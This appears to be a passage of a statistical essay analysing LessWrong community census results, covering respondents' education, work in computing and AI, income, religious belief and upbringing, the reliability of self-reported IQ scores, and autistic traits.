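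| 2023 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 35.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 69.5 |
| 2024 | 4.7 | 23.0 | 1.8 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 70.4 |

The share of respondents with "none" as their degree fell sharply between 2011 and 2012 because the form changed. The 2011 form had no "high school" option, so people who had finished school but not university counted as having no degree. The three lowest categories for 2012 add up to 36.8%, close to the 38.8% in 2011.

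"None" is still ambiguous. Some of the 13 people who chose it in 2024 may be teenagers still at school, and others may have finished school but not count a diploma as a degree. The options also fit some countries badly. After the 2016 census, an Australian reader explained that his country has technical certificates between high school and a bachelor's degree, and that he had chosen "2-year degree" for a one-year course. Another had done an honours year, which falls between a bachelor's and a master's.

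A bigger problem is that many respondents haven't finished studying. In 2023, 162 of 551 people said they had not completed their formal education, and 67 were unsure. A 19-year-old in the second year of a physics degree falls in the same "high school" category as a 50-year-old who never went to university.

The published totals don't break degrees down by age, but they do limit what share of older respondents could have one. In 2023, 381 people had at least a bachelor's degree and 505 were aged 20 or over. If nobody under 20 had a degree, about 75% of the older group did. In 2024, between 64% and 87% of the 222 respondents who weren't students had a degree. The higher figure (193 people) assumes that none of that year's 52 students had a degree yet, and the lower (141 people) assumes that all 52 were already graduates taking a further degree.

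The share of respondents with at least a bachelor's degree has risen by more than eight percentage points since 2012, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the share of students fell from 41% in 2012 to 19% in 2024, so much of the rise probably comes from having fewer respondents who were still working on a degree. The rise is therefore weak evidence that LessWrong attracts more educated people than it used to.

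### Computing and AI

The next table shows the fields respondents work or study in, and then two of the answers to a separate question about what they currently do. "Computing other than AI" combines the census's "practical" category (programming, IT and so on) with academic computer science, because the 2011 write-up has a single figure for "computer scientists".

| Census | Computing other than AI | AI | All computing | Students | In for-profit work |
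|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 33.6 | 3.9 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 38.5 |
| 2012 | 35.9 | 3.4 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 31.1 |
| 2013 | 38.3 | 2.9 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 34.2 |
| 2014 | 40.4 | 2.9 | 43.3 | 37.1 | 33.0 |
| 2016 | 37.5 | 3.5 | 41.0 | – | – |
| 2022 | 41.0 | 18.0 | 59.0 | 20.2 | 39.3 |
| 2023 | 40.9 | 15.6 | 56.5 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| 2024 | 42.3 | 15.4 | 57.7 | 18.9 | 40.0 |

The 2016 write-up reports that 31.4% of respondents were students, but that figure is probably too low. It is 968 students as a share of all 3,083 people who opened the survey, and only about 2,300 of them answered the neighbouring questions. If about 2,300 people also answered the question about work, about 42% of them were students. The answers about work add up to 3,040, apparently because people could choose more than one.

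Programmers and computer scientists have made up about two fifths of respondents since at least 2014. The share in AI was tiny in every census up to 2016, although AI had been a topic on the site from the start. It had grown about fivefold, to 18.0%, by the next census with published results on the question, which opened at the end of January 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two months earlier, and hardly anyone can have changed career that fast, so most of the growth must have come before the chatbot boom. The share has fallen slightly since, but the change could easily be due to chance.

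AI's share of respondents may have grown because people in AI joined the site or existing users moved into the field. It may also have grown because many people in other fields stopped answering. The raw counts make this second explanation hard to dismiss. 79 people in AI took the 2016 census and 82 took the 2023 one, while the number from all other fields fell from about 2,150 to 444. Both probably happened. The 2016 survey's wide reach may have diluted AI's share that year, but the share was no higher in 2014.

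Mathematics, physics and engineering declined the most, from a combined 20.1% of respondents in 2014 to 11.6% in 2024. Some of this decline may come from the same people changing fields after their studies, since many mathematics and physics students go on to work in software or AI. The census doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show how many did.

The AI category is also vague. It includes students, and it doesn't separate people who try to make AI safe from people who build it, or researchers from engineers. Screwtape, who reused the options from earlier years, wrote in his 2024 census write-up that AI work would at some point become ordinary practical computing, and probably already had. A programmer who builds products on a language model could reasonably choose either AI or practical computing.

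The AI field category also doesn't include everyone involved in AI safety. In 2024, 62 people called themselves members of the AI alignment community, but only 41 people gave AI as their field, so at least 21 members worked or studied in another field or skipped the question.

### Employers and income

Of the 275 people who described their work in 2024, 110 worked for for-profit employers, 52 were students, 29 were unemployed, 27 were self-employed and 27 worked for non-profits. Nine worked for governments, eight taught at universities and eight said they were independently wealthy.

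The non-profit share more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, from 3.9% to 9.8%, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. This fits the growth of effective altruism and AI safety over the same period, since many organisations in both fields are charities. However, the census doesn't record employers' names, and the share varied widely between years (12.0% in 2022, 6.6% in 2023).

Unemployment was 10.5%, up from 6.9% in 2014. The form no longer lists "homemaker", so stay-at-home parents may now choose "unemployed", although only eight people chose "homemaker" in 2014.

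The median income was $35,000 in 2012 and $37,000 in 2013. Scott Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* (2015) gives $30,800, and *2022 Survey Results* gives $70,000. The 2022 figure comes from only 115 people, and the middle half of their incomes ranged from $20,000 to $157,500.

Mean income in the 2022 census was $119,235, which puzzled Screwtape, because no earlier census he looked at had a mean above about $73,000. The fall in the number of students is a good explanation, along with inflation of about a quarter since 2014 and the larger share of people in AI. These explain the rise better than Screwtape's best guess, which was that earlier surveys had more respondents and so more ordinary incomes to lower the mean. A small sample makes a mean less reliable but doesn't push it upwards, and with incomes it is more likely to miss the few very high earners who raise the mean. The mean is a poor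 guide anyway. In 2013 it was $73,226, with a standard deviation of $423,310, so a handful of enormous answers must have affected it.

### Religious belief

The options for religious views have stayed roughly the same since 2009, so religion is one of the better census questions for comparing years. The write-up of the 2016 demographics does not cover religion.

| Census | Atheist, not spiritual | Atheist, spiritual | All atheists | Agnostic | Deist, pantheist, etc. | Lukewarm theist | Committed theist |
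|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 81.7 | 3.0 | 84.8 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 74.5 | 10.0 | 84.6 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 84.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 2013 | 72.1 | 8.2 | 80.3 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 2014 | 70.9 | 10.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 70.5 | 5.5 | 76.0 | 15.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 2023 | 67.1 | 10.4 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
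| 2024 | 64.4 | 13.5 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

Between 2022 and 2024 the total share of atheists barely changed, but the share of spiritual atheists more than doubled. A rise that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the 2022 share was unusually low, so the rise doesn't show that LessWrong is becoming more spiritual. The 2024 share is only three points above the 2014 share of 10.1%, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten.

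It also isn't clear what "spiritual" means here. One reader of the 2011 results wondered whether it covered people who believe in the supernatural but not in a god, as some Buddhists do. Another took it to mean dedicating your life to something more important than yourself. A committed effective altruist could be spiritual in the second sense without believing in anything supernatural.

The longer decline in atheism is better supported. Atheists made up about 85% of respondents in the first three censuses in the table and 78% in 2024, a drop too large to put down to chance. Growth in the shares of agnostics and lukewarm theists seems to account for most of the drop. Committed theists have stayed at around 4% since 2013.

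A separate question asks for the probability that God exists, and the answers have moved in the same direction. *Survey Results* reports an average of 4.2% in 2009, and the average was 8.3% in 2014 and 13.2% in 2022. The median also rose, from 0% to 1%, which is a useful check because a few believers can pull up the average. Some readers in 2009 thought "God" might include whoever was running a computer simulation of our universe, a creator who wouldn't be supernatural. That can't account for the rise since 2014, because the average probability that we live in a simulation barely changed, from 24.3% in 2014 to 24.7% in 2022.

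In 2024, fewer respondents believed in a god than practised a religion. Forty-four named a religion they practised, after Screwtape removed the 83 who had picked "Not religious, but I wanted to click a button". Only 31 called themselves theists, deists or something similar, so at least 13 of the 44 did not. The 44 included 18 Christians, seven Jews and six Buddhists. An atheist can keep Jewish customs or practise a secular form of Buddhism.

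A few odd answers can easily distort the results for groups this small. In 2022 all three people in the category for Christians who were neither Catholic nor Protestant gave at least a 1% probability that shape-shifting lizard people control the world. Screwtape didn't think that the people who gave such answers were simply trolling. The latest census has one option for all Christians, as he announced in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), so its results will no longer distinguish Catholics from Protestants among believers.

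### Upbringing

Most respondents did not grow up in atheist homes. The next table compares the views of their families with their own in 2024.

| Religious views in 2024 | Family while growing up | Respondent now |
|---|---|---|
| Committed theist | 29.7 | 4.0 |
| Lukewarm theist | 33.0 | 5.1 |
| Agnostic | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| Atheist but spiritual | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| Atheist and not spiritual | 17.9 | 64.4 |
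| Mixed, deist or other | 8.8 | 2.2 |

Eighty-one respondents came from committed theist families, but only 25 respondents were theists of any kind. The two columns don't show which families those 25 came from, but even if all 25 came from committed theist families, the other 56 people from those families (69%) did not share their family's belief in a god. Of the 171 people from committed or lukewarm theist families, at least 146 (85%) were not theists themselves.

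"Left religion" slightly overstates the change for some respondents, because the question is about their family's views, and a child of believers may never have believed.

Respondents' religious upbringing hardly changed between 2011 and 2024. The share from committed theist families went from 27.2% to 29.7%, and the share from lukewarm theist families went from 32.7% to 33.0%. More religious childhoods are therefore unlikely to explain the fall in atheism over that period. The 2009 census used a different scale, from "extremely religious" to "explicitly atheist", so its figures aren't comparable with the later ones.

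In 2024, 36.1% of respondents had a Protestant family background, 28.6% Catholic, 9.3% Jewish, 3.0% Hindu and 1.9% Muslim. The Jewish share has been between 8% and 10% in every census since 2011, several times the Jewish share of the American population. Few of these respondents can be Israelis, since only three respondents in 2024 lived in Israel.

The question about family religion asks about the last time the respondent's family practised a religion, which might have been in a grandparent's time. That is why only 6.7% said their family had not been religious in living memory, although 28.6% had grown up in atheist or agnostic homes.

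### Did LessWrong turn people into atheists?

The census can't show whether LessWrong changed respondents' religious beliefs. Respondents report what they believe now and what their families believed when they were children, but not what they themselves believed when they found the site. The Sequences argue against religion at some length, and many respondents have read them, so the site may have influenced their beliefs.

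Many respondents were probably atheists before they found LessWrong. In 2011, 134 respondents named a blog that had referred them to the site, and 18 of them named Common Sense Atheism, more than any other blog.

If the site changed people's minds about religion, we would expect long-standing members to be less religious than newcomers. The evidence is mixed. In 2009 Alexander found that people who had been around longer and read more of the early essays were more likely to accept two unusual ideas defended there, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and freezing the dead, but he found no such link with belief in God. In 2011 and 2012 long-standing members gave a lower probability that God exists, but in 2013 time in the community was not correlated with anything of interest.

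Even a consistent link would be hard to interpret, because believers might simply leave sooner. For example, if 200 people join, 20 of them theists, and half of the non-theists but only a quarter of the theists remain after five years, there will be 90 non-theists and five theists left. The share of theists will have fallen from 10% to about 5%, even if nobody changed their mind. The same pattern would appear if people who joined in the early years were more likely to be atheists when they joined than those who came later.

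A better test would be to ask the same people about their religious beliefs when they arrive at LessWrong and again some years later. The census has enough repeat respondents for a small version of this, but the published results don't link one person's answers across years. An easier option would be to ask people what they believed before they found the site, although they might misremember. Without either kind of evidence, LessWrong probably attracted mostly people who were already nonreligious and persuaded an unknown number of the rest.

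## How far can the self-reported IQ scores be trusted?

Among LessWrong census respondents who give an IQ score, the average reported score is in the upper 130s. The true average among respondents is probably about ten points lower, which would still put a typical respondent well above most people.

IQ tests compare a person's results on reasoning, vocabulary and memory tasks with those of other people the same age. Test publishers set the average score at 100 and usually set the standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) at 15. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. An IQ of 138 is 38 points, or 2.53 SDs, above average, and about one person in 180 scores that high.

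| Census | Mean reported IQ | Median | Number answering | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 145.9 | 142 | 66 | 40% |
| 2011 | 140 | – | about 300 | about 28% |
| 2012 | 138.7 | 138 | 382 | 32% |
| 2013 | 138.2 | – | – | about 32% |
| 2014 | 138.3 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 136.8 | 139 | 46 | 25% |
| 2023 | 135.4 | 135 | 137 | 25% |
| 2024 | 137.4 | 135 | 66 | 24% |

The table has no row for 2016, but Screwtape charted that year's scores from the raw data and found them slightly higher than those of 2023.

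The 2022 mean is probably too low. *2022 Survey Results* gives an SD of 24.3, about twice the usual figure, although the middle half of the answers ran from 130 to 146. A single answer of 0 would explain the high SD almost exactly. Without it, the mean would be about 140 and the SD about 13, close to the 2012 SD of 12.7.

### The 2012 dispute

After the 2012 census, one reader calculated that LessWrong had lost 7.18 IQ points in 3.7 years. The reader also calculated that the site had lost 52% of its "giftedness", using 132 as the threshold for being gifted, and worried that its culture might die if the trend continued. Someone replied that readers should celebrate, because inflated self-estimates were becoming more realistic.

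Another commenter fitted a straight line to 743 scores from the 2009, 2011 and 2012 censuses. The line fell by 1.9 points a year, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Chance would produce a slope that steep less than once in 10,000 times, so the fall in reported scores was real. But the date of the census explained only 2.2% of the variation in scores, so knowing which year someone answered would hardly help you guess their score.

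The fall in mean reported IQ is poor evidence that LessWrong's users had become less intelligent. Most of the fall came between 2009 and 2011, and the 2009 mean comes from 66 people, 13 of whom claimed an IQ of 160 or more. Only about one person in 30,000 scores that high. Between 2009 and 2012, the median fell by only four points, while the mean fell by seven. The 1.3-point drop in the mean between 2011 and 2012 could easily be due to chance.

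Reported scores have probably fallen a little further since then. The 2023 and 2024 answers together average about 136, nearly three points below 2012. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

### Who gives a score

People who leave the IQ question blank may have lower scores than those who answer it. If the 24% who answered in 2024 have an average IQ of 137 and everyone else averages 120, the average for the whole group is:

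0.24 × 137 + 0.76 × 120 ≈ 124

One reader of the 2012 results made the much harsher assumption that everyone who left the question blank had an IQ of 100, and got an average of 112.

There is some evidence that the real gap is smaller than in either calculation. The 2012 census also asked for scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university admissions tests. A commenter compared people who gave both an SAT score and an IQ with people who gave only an SAT score. The first group averaged 1476 out of 1600 and the second 1490, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the ACT, marked out of 36, the averages were 32.7 and 32.5. Many people may leave the IQ question blank because they have never taken an IQ test.

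This check can't cover people who gave no test scores. About a quarter of the 2012 respondents skipped every question about intelligence, and nobody knows how they would have scored.

### Old tests, bad tests and rounded memories

Many of the reported scores are old. In 2024, half of those who gave an age for their IQ test had taken it by 18, and a quarter before they were 12. The median respondent was 31. Children often take these tests because a parent or teacher thinks they are unusually bright. A child who is far ahead at eight may be less far ahead as an adult.

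Some older IQ tests for children calculated the score by dividing the child's "mental age" by their actual age and multiplying by 100. An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old would get 12 / 8 × 100 = 150. Scores calculated this way reach extreme values more often than modern ones, which may explain some of the claims above 160.

Adults can also report a number from the wrong scale. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2%, has used a test with an SD of 24, on which 148 equals 130 on the usual scale. One reader of Alexander's blog entered the number from a Mensa certificate in Alexander's survey for several years before realising that it probably came from such a test. Many free online tests are worse, because they have never been checked against a representative group and their owners may gain from giving flattering scores.

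Memory is another problem. In a commenter's cleaned-up list of the 2009 scores, 29 of the 66 were multiples of ten, compared with about seven expected if everyone had reported an exact result. Many people evidently gave a rough figure, and it is easy to round 127 up to 130.

Deliberate exaggeration is harder to measure. In 2012, people who only read the site reported about the same average IQ as people who posted, although readers had no reputation there to protect. Respondents also don't seem to overestimate their rank within the group. When they were asked in 2022 for the probability that their IQ was higher than that of most respondents, the average answer was 51.4%, and in 2023 it was 47.3%, both close to the correct average of about 50%. However, this only tests whether people know their rank, so it wouldn't show whether everyone's score was ten points too high.

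People who have taken several tests may also report their best result. To prevent this, respondents in 2013 were asked for only their most recent professional test result, but nobody could check whether they complied.

### SAT scores and an online test

Alexander added the SAT and ACT questions in 2012 because readers had ridiculed the earlier IQ figures. He also asked people to take a free puzzle test at iqtest.dk and report the result. The next table shows his results, using the conversion tables he had at the time.

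| Measure in 2012 | Number answering | Mean score | IQ equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported IQ | 382 | 138.7 | 139 |
| SAT (out of 1600) | 321 | 1485.8 | 144 |
| ACT (out of 36) | 207 | 32.7 | 143 |
| iqtest.dk | 378 | 125.6 | 126 |

Alexander concluded that the true average was in the 130s. He trusted the online test least, because many people had complained about its odd behaviour and its results did not correlate with SAT scores. One supporter of the high figures argued that anyone lying about their IQ would also have had to look up a matching SAT score, which seemed like a lot of trouble for an anonymous form.

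That is a fair argument against widespread lying, but the agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it looks. People are more likely to remember a test result if they did well, so the same bias can raise both averages. The conversion tables were also wrong. In the discussion of the 2013 results, a reader pointed out that a mid-1990s rescaling of the SAT had made high scores more common, and that the 2012 SAT average was equivalent to an IQ of only about 128.

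The online test deserves more weight than Alexander gave it. Respondents took it at about the time of the census, so they had little chance to misremember their scores, although they could retake it or leave out a bad result. Its weak correlation with the other measures is partly to be expected, because when nearly everyone scores near the top, the differences between people are small and luck accounts for more of them. Another commenter found that its correlation with self-reported IQ was only 0.2 overall but 0.45 among users with positive karma. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.) The correlation was slightly negative among users without positive karma, so their reported IQs may be especially unreliable.

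SAT and ACT scores give no sign that respondents have become less able. The average SAT score out of 1600 was 1486 in 2012, 1496 in 2022, 1499 in 2023 and 1493 in 2024. Over the same period the average ACT score rose slightly, from 32.7 to 33.4. The SAT has changed since 2012, so the comparison is rough. The small fall in reported IQs is more likely to reflect changes in who answers that question and how honestly or accurately they answer it.

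### Regression to the mean

The two best-known attempts to correct the scores rely on regression to the mean, the tendency of people who are exceptional on one measure to be less exceptional on another. An SAT score depends on general ability and on other things, such as preparation, luck and how well the test suits the person. People with very high SAT scores tend to have had several of these in their favour, and not all of them carry over to an IQ test.

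If *r* is the correlation between the two tests, the best prediction for someone drawn from the general population is:

IQ in SDs above average = *r* × SAT score in SDs above average

With a correlation of 0.8 between SAT and IQ scores, a person 2 SDs above average on the SAT should be about 1.6 SDs above average on an IQ test, which is an IQ of 124. Converting the SAT percentile directly into an IQ would give 130.

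### Alexander's revision to 128

In *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* (2024), Alexander abandoned his earlier view. He compared the 2014 LessWrong census with a 2023 survey by ClearerThinking, which makes free online tools for better reasoning. About 3,700 people took part in that survey, 1,900 of them paid crowdworkers and 1,800 from social media. It was useful because participants took cognitive tests as well as reporting their SAT scores and past IQ results.

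The tests had no established average, so Greenberg used his participants' education to estimate how far above the American average they should score, and set the scale to match. On that scale, the whole sample averaged 110, the crowdworkers 100 and the social media group 120.

Participants who gave a past IQ score claimed an average of 131 but averaged only 114 on Greenberg's tests. Their claims were still somewhat informative, with a correlation of 0.54 with the test results. Among people who claimed more than 140, however, the correlation was close to zero, so someone claiming 155 was about as likely to do well as someone claiming 142.

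People also remembered their SAT results selectively. Those who could give a score averaged 116 on the cognitive tests, compared with 104 for those who had taken the SAT but forgotten the result and 110 for those who had never taken it.

Finally, Alexander replaced his old SAT conversion table with one that allowed for regression to the mean, which cut the SAT-based estimate for LessWrong from 140 to 132. He combined that with a rough estimate based on respondents' education and settled on an IQ of about 128, which about one person in 30 reaches.

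Alexander's explanation for the remaining gap was that even good IQ tests stop working somewhere above 130. The roughly 150 LessWrong respondents who named a reputable test reported an average of 140, slightly higher than everyone else, so bad online tests can't be the main reason for LessWrong's high scores. Alexander suggested treating any score above 135 as 135. Doing this to the 2009 scores lowers their mean from about 145 to 134, which removes most, but not all, of that year's excess over 128.

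The estimate depends heavily on Greenberg's scale. A commenter on a later post objected that graduates who take an online survey may not have the same average IQ as graduates in general. The commenter proposed comparing graduates among the crowdworkers with graduates from Greenberg's social network. If their scores differed, the two groups couldn't both match the average American graduate. Alexander took the crowdworkers' average of exactly 100 as a sign that the scale was right, but some of his readers expected crowdworkers to be above average, since people who struggle to read are unlikely to do paid tasks online. If their true average is 105, every score on the scale should be five points higher.

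Alexander also had doubts about using education to estimate IQ on LessWrong. He had estimated the group's education level by eye, and the method underestimates clever people who never finished a degree. It also can't distinguish between people who have the highest qualification.

### The argument for 122

In December 2024 a LessWrong post titled *The average rationalist IQ is about 122* argued that Alexander had not corrected far enough. The calculation from the 2014 SAT scores goes as follows:

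1. The median SAT score was 1490, which is 2.42 SDs above average.
2. Multiplying by a correlation of 0.80 gives 1.93 SDs, or an IQ of 129.
3. In the ClearerThinking data, people who remembered their SAT score had an average IQ six points above the whole sample, so subtracting six gives 123.

The post also corrected the self-reported IQs by subtracting 17 points, the amount by which ClearerThinking participants had overstated theirs (131 compared with 114). This lowered the LessWrong figure from 138 to 121. The same two methods gave averages between 121.5 and 125 for every LessWrong census the author tried.

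The starting figure of 2.42 SDs is reasonable but uncertain. The median was a sensible choice because a few very low answers may have pulled the 2014 mean down to 1446. The author acknowledged that it is hard to find SAT figures for all young Americans, not just test-takers. Test-takers are probably more able than average, so comparing respondents only with them would understate how unusual a score of 1490 is. On the other hand, many students take the SAT more than once and remember their best result.

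The multiplication by 0.80 caused the most disagreement. It is correct if you know only someone's SAT score, or if a group chose its members by SAT score, but neither condition applies to LessWrong. One commenter argued that the site attracts people with high general ability, which raises both SAT scores and IQs, so the average IQ should be about as far above the mean as the average SAT score.

The disagreement is easier to see with a general formula. Suppose that people end up on LessWrong because of some trait that has a correlation of *a* with IQ and *b* with SAT scores. If the relationships are linear, then:

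average IQ in SDs = (*a* / *b*) × average SAT score in SDs

The answer depends on what the trait is, as the next table shows.

| What draws people to LessWrong | *a* / *b* | IQ | IQ after subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the SAT measures | 0.80 | 129 | 123 |
| Something equally related to both tests | 1.00 | 136 | 130 |
| Whatever IQ tests measure | 1.25 | 145 | 139 |

The post's author replied that the commenters' reasoning led to absurd results. If rationalists were 1.85 SDs taller than average, height had a 0.2 correlation with IQ, and the group selected its members purely by IQ, their average IQ would have to be 9.25 SDs above the mean, which is impossible. A critic answered that this only proves that IQ isn't the only reason people join. Most rationalists are men, for example, and men are taller.

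The critics were right that nothing justifies exactly 0.80, but the true multiplier is probably less than 1. LessWrong consists of long essays, many about mathematics and probability, and the SAT tests reading and mathematics. Full IQ tests also measure abilities such as processing speed, which matter less for enjoying an essay. A multiplier between 0.80 and 1.00 gives an IQ between 129 and 136 before any subtraction.

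Subtracting six points is probably too much. The ClearerThinking sample included many people with ordinary or poor SAT results, who had little reason to remember them. Alexander thought this bias would matter less in a more able group. In the 2023 census, respondents entered 192 SAT scores, and 274 respondents lived in the United States. If each score came from a different American, 70% of the American respondents reported one. For the whole group to average six points less than those who reported a score, the other 30% would have to average 20 points less. In the ClearerThinking data, the gap between people who remembered their score and people who had forgotten it was only 12 points. A 12-point gap would justify subtracting about four points, which gives a range of 125 to 132.

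The 17-point correction to self-reported IQs has a similar weakness and could be too large for LessWrong. Alexander thought that most of the error in the ClearerThinking sample came from unreliable online tests, but LessWrong respondents who named good tests reported scores at least as high as the rest. He suggested subtracting 10 to 15 points from what his own readers report, which would lower an average of 138 to between 123 and 128.

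Other commenters judged the estimates by the rationalists they knew. One thought 128 sounded right, another thought the average was near 120, and a third thought people at meetups were obviously cleverer than Mensa members. These impressions are weak evidence, since people choose their friends and can't measure IQ through conversation.

### What the evidence supports

The average IQ of census respondents is probably between 120 and 132, most likely in the middle or upper 120s. The estimates from corrected SAT scores, the 2012 online test and the more moderate corrections to self-reported IQs all overlap there. About 9% of people have an IQ of at least 120, and about 2% have one of at least 132. The range is wide because every method has a serious flaw. For instance, SAT scores are missing for almost all respondents outside the United States, who make up half of the total.

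The average for all of LessWrong's users could be higher or lower, since the census mostly reaches committed ones.

Even an exact average IQ would be a poor guide to how well respondents reason. The 2012 census asked them to guess the mathematician Thomas Bayes's birth year and say how confident they were of being within 20 years. Among those who were about 50% confident, only 17% were right. Alexander found that about 210 respondents with at least two years in the community and at least 100 karma were just as overconfident. This was a single question, and he wondered whether it was unusually hard, but respondents also did badly on the next year's calibration questions.

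IQ scores also can't show whether respondents are right about AI. Many AI researchers would presumably score just as high, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

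## How common are autism and autistic traits among respondents?

About 7% of the people who answered the autism question in the 2014 LessWrong census had a formal diagnosis, and another 12% had diagnosed themselves. Higher estimates tend to come from the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ), a questionnaire on which LessWrong users score well above average.

Clinical diagnosis, self-diagnosis and the AQ are three different measures. To diagnose autism, a clinician looks for lasting difficulties with social communication and for repetitive behaviour or very intense interests, and checks that they cause real problems in the person's life. People who diagnose themselves make the same judgement without a clinician. The AQ counts autistic traits but doesn't measure whether they cause problems.

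### How the AQ works

The AQ consists of 50 statements, such as "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again". People choose one of four answers, from "definitely agree" to "definitely disagree". An answer in the autistic direction earns one point, whether it is "slightly" or "definitely", so scores run from 0 to 50. For some statements, such as one about preferring to do things with others, disagreeing earns the point.

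The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues introduced the test in *The autism-spectrum quotient (AQ)* in 2001. The table gives the average scores from their first trials.

| Group | Mean AQ |
|---|---|
| 174 randomly selected controls | 16.4 |
| Cambridge computer science students | 21.4 |
| Cambridge mathematics students | 21.8 |
| 16 winners of the British Mathematical Olympiad | 24 |
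| 58 adults with Asperger's syndrome or high-functioning autism | 35.8 |

Asperger's syndrome was a diagnosis for autistic people whose language and intelligence had developed normally. American psychiatrists merged it into autism spectrum disorder in 2013.

The controls' average of 16.4 may be too low a baseline for LessWrong, because most respondents are men and men score higher than women. The University of Cambridge later reported an average of 21.6 for men in a survey of about half a million people. Those people chose to take the test online, as LessWrong users did, so they are probably the better comparison.

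### Why a high score is not a diagnosis

In the original study, 80% of the diagnosed adults and 2% of the controls scored 32 or more, and 32 became the usual cut-off. The probability that someone who scores 35 is autistic also depends on how common autism is.

Take 10,000 adults, 2% of whom are autistic. Of the 200 autistic people, 160 score 32 or more. So do 196 of the 9,800 others, because 2% of a very large group is still a lot of people. The probability that a high scorer is autistic is therefore:

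P(autistic | 32 or more) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.45

More than half of the high scorers are not autistic. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the 2% of 174 controls who scored 32 or more, which is only three or four people. If 5% of non-autistic people scored that high, only a quarter of the high scorers would be autistic.

### The polls of May 2010

The first figures for LessWrong come from the user Roko. He had seen some evidence that people with Asperger's were more likely to judge actions by their consequences, a common view on LessWrong, and wanted to know how many of the site's users had the syndrome. In *Do you have High-Functioning Asperger’s Syndrome?* he listed diagnostic criteria, linked to a copy of the AQ in WIRED's *Take The AQ Test* (2001) and asked readers to record their answers in a poll.

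*Aspergers Poll Results*, published by Roko on 13 May 2010, reported the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) scores of 82 respondents to a LessWrong poll. The average score was 27. Twenty-one people (26%) scored 32 or more, and five scored 16 or less. Four people (5%) already had a diagnosis of Asperger's, compared with an estimated 0.36% of the population.

Another four people ticked all five diagnostic criteria in the poll. Roko counted each as half a case and wrote that LessWrong had roughly 25 times the normal rate of Asperger's, but his numbers give six cases out of 82, or about 20 times the normal rate.

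Roko also estimated how many of the high scorers would qualify for a diagnosis. In the original research, 11 Cambridge students who scored 32 or more agreed to an interview. Seven met the criteria, although the researchers made no formal diagnosis because the students were not in distress. Roko multiplied 26% by 7/11 to get an estimate of 16% for LessWrong. But 11 people are far too few for a reliable estimate. The margin of error on 7/11 runs from about 31% to 89%, which puts the LessWrong figure anywhere between 8% and 23%, even if LessWrong users resemble Cambridge students.

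The comparison with the Olympiad winners is just as unreliable, because there were only 16 of them. If scores in both groups have a standard deviation of about 7, chance would produce a three-point gap more than one time in ten. One commenter noticed that the AQ gives a point for finding numbers fascinating. Mathematicians can earn that point without any social difficulties, so some of the link between mathematics and high scores comes from the test itself.

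Most of the critics were more worried about who had answered. Roko had put the link at the end of a long post about Asperger's, where people who suspected they had the condition were the most likely to reach it. One commenter recalled a blog poll in which about 5% of respondents were gay when the question was part of an unrelated survey, and about 15% when the blog advertised the poll as about sexual orientation. The same commenter estimated that about 1% of the site's roughly 8,000 daily visitors had taken Roko's poll. At the normal rate, about 29 of the 8,000 would have Asperger's, and if 14% of those 29 had responded, they would account for all four diagnoses.

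To test for response bias, Roko asked people who had seen the first poll and decided against taking it to take it now. If the first group had included unusually many autistic people, the second should have had fewer. *Aspergers Survey Re-results*, from 29 May, reports that 186 more people answered and gives combined figures of 28% with scores of 32 or more and 7.5% with a diagnosis, both slightly higher than before. Roko concluded that response bias was probably not distorting the results much.

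This ruled out only one kind of bias. Everyone in both rounds had opened a post about Asperger's, so the second round couldn't show how these respondents differed from readers who had scrolled past it. One of the critics had guessed that LessWrong users who didn't know the survey was about Asperger's would average 21 on the AQ.

The answers about diagnostic criteria are the least useful part of the poll. Forty-eight per cent of the first group said they had "severe impairment in reciprocal social interaction", nearly ten times the share with a diagnosis. People who have never seen a severe case have little idea what psychiatrists mean by "severe". One reader scored 27 on the AQ but said none of the criteria applied, while another scored 19 and ticked two.

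### What the censuses found

The 2012 census included the AQ among many unrelated questions, which avoided the worst problem with Roko's polls. The average score was 24.1 and the median was 24. This is almost exactly the Olympiad winners' average and about halfway between Roko's 27 and the critic's guess of 21. A quarter of the scores were 17 or below and a quarter were 30 or above, so at most a quarter of those who gave a score scored 32 or higher.

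Only 367 of the 1,195 respondents gave an AQ score, probably because they had to take a separate test to get one. People who enjoy scored tests may have more autistic traits than those who skip them, so the average for all respondents could be lower. The published standard deviation of 12.2 also looks too high for scores with this spread. A few impossible answers, such as an IQ typed into the wrong box, would explain it but barely affect the median.

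Taken at face value, the 2012 average is nearly eight points above the controls in the original study but only two or three points above the men in the large online survey. LessWrong users seem to have more autistic traits than other people, but much of the gap with the controls probably comes from differences in sex ratio and in who chooses to take the test.

The 2014 census asked about diagnoses instead. For "autism spectrum", respondents could choose "Yes, I was formally diagnosed", "Yes, I self-diagnosed" or "No".

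| Answer in 2014 | Number | Share of those answering |
|---|---|---|
| Formally diagnosed | 98 | 7.0% |
| Self-diagnosed | 168 | 11.9% |
| No | 1,143 | 81.1% |

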